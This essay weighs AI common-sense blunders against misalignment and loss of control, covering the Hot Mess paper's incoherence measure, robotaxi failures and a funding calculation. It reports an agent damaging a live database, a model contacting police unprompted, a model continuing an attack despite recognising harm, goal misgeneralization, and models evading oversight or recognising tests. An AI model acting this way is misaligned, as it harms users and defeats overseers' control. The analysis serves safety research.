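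Another argument is that common-sense failures shrink as systems improve, while misalignment may not. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, describes how training might produce a system with a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Greater ability would make that system better at pursuing the wrong goal. If greater ability also fixes common-sense failures, the argument goes, safety researchers should leave those failures to developers and work on misalignment.

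Progress on these blunders has been uneven. The best SimpleBench score more than doubled in two years and passed the human average, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse on the car wash question than GPT-5. Some people who worry about catastrophe also want work on robustness. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others wrote in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that companies and public funders should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety, including research on making AI behave predictably in new situations.

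### The case for high priority

Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, have long argued that unreliable AI is a more pressing danger than superintelligent AI. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Mitchell's main short-term worry was that people would give AI systems too much autonomy without understanding their limitations. Marcus and Ernest Davis made a similar case the same year in *Rebooting AI*.

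Two incidents support the worry about autonomy. Jason Lemkin let an agent work on a live database, and Anthropic let a small model act freely on random webpages without expecting it to write to the police. An expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted likewise warned that when companies rush to use AI, developers may ignore unusual cases that can cause havoc, especially in finance.

Even if these failures matter, improving common sense may not be the best way to prevent them. If the trouble comes from giving a system too much authority, giving it less is quicker than improving its judgement. This is good advice for a company choosing what its agent can access. But much of the value of an agent or a driverless car comes from not needing a person there. Every restriction reduces that value, so companies will keep loosening the restrictions as soon as the systems seem good enough.

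A stronger reason for concern is that the same software is copied across many machines, so a flaw in Waymo's software is in thousands of cars. Bengio and colleagues suggest that AI agents may also fail together if they share an underlying model, although they found little evidence of this in practice so far. A vast number of products now use a few models from a few companies, so the same misjudgement could occur in hospitals, banks and shops at the same time. An update can also reach every copy, but Waymo's first fixes for school buses and closed lanes didn't end either problem.

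### Understanding what people mean

The most ambitious argument for giving these failures high priority is that a system without common sense can't do what people want, even if that is its goal, because instructions leave almost everything out. Someone who asks a robot to make dinner doesn't add that it mustn't start a fire.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a household robot that has to feed hungry children and finds the fridge empty. It sees the family cat, works out its nutritional value and cooks it, because it doesn't know that people care far more about the cat than about the food it could provide. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that machines should therefore be uncertain about what people want, learn it from how they behave, and check before doing anything drastic.

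On this argument, common-sense failures and misalignment are closely related. Bengio and colleagues write that a system can become misaligned when it is given a goal that only roughly matches the intended one. A person given a badly worded goal usually uses everyday knowledge to work out what was meant. A system that could do the same would be much safer to instruct.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people with this worry underestimate how early such a flaw would show. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with something important. Mitchell, in a 2019 article for the New York Times, doubted that a machine could be superintelligent without any grasp of what people mean. Today's language models partly support both views, since they answer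 no when asked whether the robot should cook the cat.

But a system can know what people want and not act on it. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in Anthropic's replays even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. More everyday knowledge would not have stopped it. Misalignment can also occur without an instruction. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

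So common sense is necessary but not sufficient for following instructions as people mean them. The argument is a good reason to care whether systems use everyday knowledge when they act, but it doesn't give much reason to expect that fixing common sense will also fix misalignment.

### Erratic mistakes and steady ones

How much these failures matter in the long run also depends on how very capable AI will go wrong. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that people who worry about misalignment usually assume a superintelligent system would pursue its goal consistently. Humans, apparently the most intelligent species on Earth, often undermine themselves and change their minds. He called this being a "hot mess" and suggested that more intelligent systems might be less consistent. If so, future accidents would look more like blunders than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal.

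Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this. They ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

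The car wash question shows how this works. Score "drive" as 1 and "walk" as 0. A model that says "walk" every time has an average of 0, so its bias² is 1, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten:

- bias² = (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09
- variance = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- incoherence = 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21) = 70%

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 tries per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the same formula.

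Their clearest result is that incoherence rose with the length of the work. Questions that took more reasoning, and repairs that took more steps, produced less consistent errors. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have explained this. They therefore also compared longer and shorter tries at each question. The longer tries were about as accurate, but their errors were noticeably less consistent.

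Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the size of these models increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so they may have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

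The last piece of evidence is a small survey in Sohl-Dickstein's original post. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. The entries that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other. These rankings are the opinions of 11 people, so they are very weak evidence about machines.

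As statistical theory predicts, averaging *E* answers reduced variance in proportion to 1/*E* and left bias unchanged. A larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly in most cases. But an agent can't average over several attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to study badly chosen training goals, though they acknowledge that their own tasks didn't really involve any. They do not conclude that researchers should work on common sense instead of alignment.

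### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

The incoherence measure doesn't separate blunders from misalignment. Thirty-three models got the car wash question wrong every time, so their incoherence is zero and their error is all bias, which Hägele and colleagues associate with misalignment. Yet nobody thinks those models were pursuing a hidden goal. Waymo's cars also erred consistently when they drove into closed lanes. Conversely, a system that had a bad goal but acted on it only when it saw a good chance would look erratic.

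"Incoherence" is also an odd name for this measure. On any question with just one right and one wrong outcome, a model with a success rate of *p* has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Its incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is exactly *p*. GPT-5 was 70% incoherent on the car wash question because it was right 70% of the time. The same applies to the software repairs, which Hägele and colleagues scored with pass-or-fail tests. High incoherence there means that the tests a model fails tend to be ones it often passes, which is useful to know.

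In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper gets much of its persuasive force from the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model that almost never errs would count as highly incoherent if nearly all of its tiny error came from variance, yet it could be just as able to pursue a goal. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because its behavior doesn't vary. RobertM also reads the results on model size differently, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, became more coherent with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions.

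One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of this, that a better name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency", and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference site uses "incoherence", but the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

Even the result about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

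Others doubt that incoherence would be very reassuring. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that humans often sabotage themselves and still control what happens to gorillas. Another, on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, would prefer to ask how much a system influences its surroundings, not how coherent it is.

The paper's practical finding is still useful. When an agent fails at a long task, trying again may well give a different result, so a single success or failure is poor evidence of what it will do next time. The paper is a much weaker guide to priorities, because its experiments used old models on tasks with known answers and can't show whether a far more capable system would pursue a goal of its own.

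### Could better common sense make AI more dangerous?

Some of the abilities that would help a system escape control are close to common sense. Bengio and colleagues' list includes inferring what people believe, planning around obstacles, and recognising when it is being tested. A model that understands why Mary can't know about the mouldy crisps is also better placed to understand what its overseers don't know. In the experiments they reviewed, models that tried to evade oversight typically failed in basic ways or got caught. This clumsiness has been a safeguard. Better judgement would remove it, and would also make an agent more useful to a fraudster.

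This is a fair objection to treating all work on common sense as safety work, since better everyday reasoning is mostly a product improvement. But clumsiness won't last as a safeguard, because companies lose money by it and will keep reducing it whatever safety researchers do. The objection is also weak for self-driving cars, since knowing that a towed pickup follows the tow truck doesn't help a robotaxi deceive anyone.

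Outsiders should probably prefer work that reduces harm from blunders without making the underlying model more capable, such as secret test scenes, incident records and limits on what an agent can do without approval.

### An expected-harm example

Suppose a funder has to give a sum of money either to reducing common-sense failures or to preventing loss of control. Every input here is an assumption:

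- Common-sense failures will kill 10,000 people over the next ten years, and the money would prevent 10% of those deaths.
- Loss of control would kill all eight billion people alive, with probability *p*.
- The money would reduce *p* by one part in 100,000 of its value.

Spending on common sense then saves 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 lives. Spending on loss of control saves, on average,

8,000,000,000 × *p* × 0.00001 = 80,000 × *p*.

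| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected lives saved by work on loss of control | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8 | Common sense |
| 0.1% | 80 | Common sense |
| 1% | 800 | Common sense, narrowly |
| 5% | 4,000 | Loss of control |
| 16.2% | about 13,000 | Loss of control |

The two are equal when the probability of extinction is 1.25%. Somebody who agrees with the median researcher in the 2023 survey should therefore fund work on loss of control, while somebody who puts the probability at 0.1% should not, even if they agree on everything else about AI.

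The third assumption matters as much as *p*, though people argue about it far less. If the money reduced the risk by only one part in a million, the break-even probability would rise to 12.5%. Nobody has measured the size of this reduction, and it isn't clear how anyone could. The assumed 10,000 deaths is far above anything on record, although it might be too low if AI takes over much more driving and medical advice.

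Some people reject this kind of calculation because it lets a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweigh any amount of certain harm. Others think it underestimates the loss, since extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The example can't settle that disagreement, but it shows why quoting the day's robotaxi incidents won't persuade someone whose *p* is 10%, and why quoting a 10% estimate won't persuade someone who thinks the number is made up.

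### Regulators, companies and funders

Road regulators such as NHTSA and California's DMV don't need a view on extinction, because they have power over cars that enter closed lanes but not over biological weapons or rogue superintelligence. They should rank common-sense failures near the top of their concerns about automated driving, because cars share these failures and crash totals don't reveal them. But Waymo has a low injury rate on city streets, so taking all its cars off the road over a strange failure could cause more injuries than it prevented. California's ban is a sensible response because it covers only freeways.

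How much priority a company should give these failures depends on what its AI system can do. A chatbot that suggests recipes needs testing for bad advice and little else. An agent that can pay invoices and read customer records needs more attention, because it could make a stupid payment, follow instructions that an outsider hid on a webpage, or pursue an aim nobody intended. The best first step is to cut back the agent's permissions, since all three failures do their damage through them and the company doesn't have to predict which one will happen. If the agent then works around its limits, the company also needs stronger monitoring.

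A research funder should look for work that nobody else will pay for, which rules out most attempts to make models reason better about everyday life. It should still fund a modest programme of independent tests, including the secret driving scenes, and public records of near misses. People on both sides of the argument should fund experiments that replay incidents to find their cause. Most of the remaining budget should go to misuse, misalignment and loss of control, where companies have less reason to act. A funder who puts the chance of catastrophe well below 1% could reasonably spend more of that remaining budget on failures that are already happening.
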